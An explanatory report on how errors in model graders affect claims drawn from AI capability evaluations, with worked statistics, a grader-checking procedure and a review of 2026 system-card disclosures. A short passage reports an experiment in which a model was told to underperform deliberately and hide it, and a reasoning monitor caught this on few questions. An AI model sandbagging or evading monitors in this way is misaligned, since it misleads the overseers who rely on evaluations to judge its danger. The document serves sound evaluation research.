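Stronger graders may need less correction. Xu and colleagues tested 15 graders on answers made of true and false statements, some with impressive but empty elaboration. For five of the cheaper graders, the correction raised the share of the five best answers they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. Most of the leading models found all five without it, and the correction made Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly worse. However, the samples for some leading models were tiny, with only one set of answers for Claude Opus 4.8. Counting true statements is also much easier than judging a legal memo.

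## Which claims about a model's capabilities can a model-graded score support?

A developer can use the same score to argue that its new model is better than the last one, that the model works at a professional's level, or that it can't do something dangerous and is safe to release. The grader's errors affect each argument differently. The comparison is valid if the errors affect both models equally, but the claim about professional-level work requires the score itself to be accurate. The claim that the model can't do something dangerous depends mostly on how often the grader marks good work as a failure.

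### One model is better than another

Evaluators can support a comparison between two models without knowing how good either one really is, but they need to show that the grader's bias differs between the models by less than the gap in their scores.

Suppose the grader gives model A a score of 62% and model B 58%. Experts re-mark 200 random responses from each model and disagree with the grader on about 10% of them. The estimate of the grader's bias then has a margin of error of about 4 points for each model, and the estimated difference between the two biases has a margin of about 6 points. That margin is larger than the 4-point gap between the scores, so the check can't show which model is better. Reducing the margin on the difference to 4 points would take about 480 expert marks per model. For a gap of 20 points, 50 marks per model would usually be enough.

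The same grader also has to mark both models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's testing and safeguards, advises against comparing its safety scores directly with those in earlier cards because the company's graders and datasets change over time.

### A model performs at a stated level

To support a claim that a model scores at least 80%, evaluators need to know how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. The closer the score is to 80%, the more precisely they need to know these error rates. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks and calls any score above 0.80 notable. If grading errors had inflated the first score by 0.01, the correct score would not be above that threshold.

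Developers often compare a model's performance with that of human experts. For a fair comparison, the experts must take the same test, and the same grader must mark both sets of answers. If the grader wrongly fails 10% of good answers from both the model and the experts, both scores fall by the same proportion and their order stays correct. If people mark the experts' answers and a stricter model grader marks the model's, the model can look worse than experts who are no better.

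Differences in the test can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human experts' scores and found Gemini ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But on one test, the experts had to select every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one. This makes the comparison too favourable to Gemini, even though the tests are multiple choice and grading errors play no part.

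### A model cannot do something

When a developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a false pass is a safer error than a false fail. A false pass makes the model look more capable than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. A false fail records a success as a failure, which can lead the developer to release a model that is over the capability limit.

Suppose a developer considers a model safe to release if it succeeds on fewer than 20% of a set of tasks. The grader records a pass rate of 12%, and its false-pass rate is 2%. The table uses the formula from the previous section to show how the true pass rate depends on the false-fail rate.

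| False-fail rate | True pass rate | Recorded failures that are really successes | Grader's agreement with experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 13% | 3% | 96% |
| 40% | 17% | 8% | 91% |
| 48% | 20% | 11% | 89% |
| 60% | 26% | 18% | 83% |

For the same recorded score, the model is under the threshold if the grader's false-fail rate is 40% and well over it if the rate is 60%. Agreement with experts is above 80% in every row, so a developer who published only the agreement rate would leave out the false-fail rate, which determines whether the model is over the threshold.

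False-fail rates of 40% or 60% may sound extreme, but they can easily arise when a task has many parts. If success requires meeting ten criteria, and the grader wrongly fails each met criterion 5% of the time, it will fail 40% of the successful attempts. At 9% per criterion, it will fail 61%. (This assumes that the errors are independent. If they tend to occur on the same attempts, the rates are lower.)

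A fixed answer key can also cause false fails when a task has several good solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which presents a benchmark of biological data analysis, describes tests built on messy historical datasets, where two agents may choose different but equally defensible cutoffs. OpenAI's Astra card reports a grading fault in SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software vulnerabilities. The public grader, a program, couldn't accurately trace each demonstrated flaw to its cause, which led to an "error ceiling". OpenAI improved the grading by having another agent investigate the cause, but doesn't report how often that agent agrees with an expert.

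Choosing a lenient grader to avoid false fails works badly when successes are rare. A grader with the error rates of Llama-4 Maverick, the most lenient model in Ren's medical test, would give a score of 59% to a model that succeeds on 10% of tasks. That score would be far too high to support a claim of inability, even though the model's true success rate is below the threshold.

Saying that a model "cannot" do a task also suggests more than a low pass rate. If the grader records no successes in 50 attempts and never fails a correct answer, the true success rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence. If the grader wrongly fails half of all successes, the limit is about 12%. Neither result shows that the model can't do the task, which matters when one success could do serious harm.

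### Failures that no grader can correct

A model may fail because it refuses to answer or deliberately does badly. The grader would be right to fail such an answer, but the failure is weak evidence about what the model can do.

OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20, OpenAI's method gives 60% and SecureBio's gives 50%. OpenAI's method is safer for claiming that a model lacks a capability. Evaluators could likewise count a response as a success whenever repeated grading gives mixed verdicts.

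Deliberate underperformance is harder to allow for. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught this on fewer than 11% of the affected questions. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it deliberately underperformed in the capability tests.

Model graders can also screen for such behaviour, but developers then have to check the results. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of one screen, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or anything else concerning. A researcher then followed up the transcripts it flagged. This can reveal false alarms, but not cases the grader missed. To estimate how many it missed, somebody would have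 to read a sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

### How to check the grader

A check for any of the three claims can follow the same steps.

1. Before testing, the evaluators fix the grader model, its prompt and the threshold.
2. They take random samples of the tested model's own responses, one from the recorded passes and one from the recorded failures.
3. Experts mark both samples without seeing the grader's verdicts. At least two experts mark some of the same responses, so that readers can see how often experts disagree.
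4. The evaluators calculate the share of each sample that the experts overturn, with a margin of error.
5. They publish these figures with the score, along with the sample sizes and the experts' qualifications.
6. They repeat the check for every new model, and whenever the grader or its prompt changes.

Let *r* be the recorded pass rate, *u* the share of recorded passes that experts overturn, and *w* the share of recorded failures that they overturn. The true pass rate is then

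$$p = r(1-u) + (1-r)w$$

To support a claim that a model can't do something, evaluators should have experts spend most of their time on recorded failures. Evaluators can make the estimate more cautious by assuming that every recorded pass is correct, which sets *u* to 0.

Suppose experts re-mark 100 randomly chosen failures from the example with a recorded pass rate of 12%, and overturn none. If a share *w* of the recorded failures were wrong, the chance of overturning none would be (1 − *w*)¹⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *w* exceeds about 3%. So *w* is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Even if all the recorded passes are right, the true pass rate is then at most 12% + 0.88 × 3%, or just under 15%. The table shows how this limit changes if the experts overturn some of the failures.

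| Failures overturned, out of 100 | Upper limit on the share of wrong failures | Upper limit on the true pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 26.4% |

The developer could therefore accept up to four overturned failures and still claim that the model is under 20%. With five, the developer would need a larger sample or a different argument. These limits treat the recorded 12% as exact, so a test with few tasks needs an extra allowance for chance. The 100 failures must also come from different responses, because marks within one response aren't independent.

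The check is practical for a major release. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes for a first review, so at that rate one expert would need about 180 hours to review 100 responses.

The expert-marked sample has to come from the tested model's own work because a grader's error rates can change from one model to the next. The correction in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* likewise assumes that the sample and the rest of the work come from the same model. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes an earlier biology grader that matched human experts in preliminary checks. The highest-scoring models it marked were GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, so the match is weak evidence about how it would mark Astra. The later biology test by Dev and colleagues is also weak evidence, because all the answers came from a weak model.

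Published error rates should also come with a definition of "positive". In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, a "positive" is a response that the grader marks as a failure, so the paper's false-positive rate is the rate of false fails. A reader who took it for the rate of false passes would correct the score in the wrong direction.

### What a reporting standard asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies advised on it. For a model-graded test, the report should name the grader and any changes made to it, describe the marking process, and state whether anyone compared the grader with human experts or another model grader. Full credit also requires an example prompt and an agreement statistic. Developers should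 also state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test.

A developer could meet the standard's grading requirements without publishing the evidence needed to claim that a model lacks a capability. It can compare its grader with another model grader, which may make the same mistakes, and it can get full credit without any validation if it briefly explains why it did none. In the standard's example of good reporting, three experts with microbiology doctorates independently mark a random 10% of responses (192 of 1,920), and their marks have an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's. This is a useful check, but a correlation doesn't show how many successful responses the grader marked as failures. The developer could count these using the experts' marks and publish the number.

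STREAM covers how fully a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are. Reed and colleagues applied it to three reports from spring 2025. The report on OpenAI's o3 at least partly met 8 of the 22 criteria that applied to its long-answer biology test. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria, including the one on stating what evidence would prove the report's conclusions wrong.

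### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's Astra card reports two biology tests with open-ended answers, in which the model has to find out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

| Test | Questions | Experts who took it | Threshold (80th-percentile expert) | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
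| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI describes where the questions came from and who the experts were. But it doesn't say in either entry who or what marked the answers, or report any check of the marks against experts. The descriptions of these two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biology research, omit the same information.

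The missing information could matter for ProtocolQA, where Astra is below the threshold. If the grader passed no wrong answers but failed 17% of correct ones, the upper bound on Astra's true score would reach 54%. But if the same grader marked the human experts' answers just as strictly, their true level would also be higher, and Astra would still be below it.

But OpenAI's decision doesn't depend on this result. Astra scored above the threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level of biological risk, so OpenAI treats it as High. OpenAI concludes that Astra is below the next level, Critical, from four other tests that compare the model's predictions with laboratory measurements. A program can score these without a model grader. OpenAI is also retiring an older test in which specialised prediction models scored the answers, because it expects it would become harder to tell whether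 a model like Astra was getting better at biology or just reproducing the scoring models' mistakes.

Anthropic takes a similar approach with Mythos 5.1. It already treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, so false passes on the two virology tasks would do little harm. It refers readers to earlier system cards for a detailed description of those tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that the scoring in another automated biology test may reject valid approaches and pass solutions that wouldn't work. It gives no rate for either error and plans to drop the test.

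Anthropic also concludes that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons. It bases this partly on ratings from human experts, who worked with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. None gave it the top score, "world-leading expert", but their scores varied widely. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. With so few experts, one person's opinion can greatly affect the result.

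The lack of information about grading matters more for AI research. OpenAI concludes that Astra is below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In one of the five tests behind this conclusion, the model has to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41, which OpenAI says is below its threshold. OpenAI doesn't explain who or what decides whether the model has found a bug, and each bug wrongly marked as missed would lower the score by 2.4 points. In another of the tests, a model grader gives a score of zero to any attempt it classes as cheating. The test has 12 tasks, so with one attempt at each, wrongly classing a single attempt as cheating could lower the average by up to 8 points. OpenAI reports no error rate for this grader.

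Developers sometimes report that experts checked the questions, but this doesn't show whether the marking is accurate. In the Rosalind card, OpenAI calls its LifeSciBench benchmark "externally expert-judged". OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a review by 453 outside experts, 97% of them with doctorates, who rated the tasks on qualities such as realism and scientific grounding. Agreement was above 96% in every category. This is good evidence that the tasks resemble real research, but a grader could still apply the tasks' rubrics badly.

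Outside testers also use rubrics; SecureBio, for example, describes some of its biology tests as open-answer and rubric-graded. According to the Astra card, a response from Astra was the first to earn full credit on both criteria of one SecureBio test. SecureBio's experts then reviewed the response and doubted its efficiency and reliability, so it may not work in practice. Their review may have caught a false pass. To support a claim that a model can't do something, experts would also have to review responses that failed.
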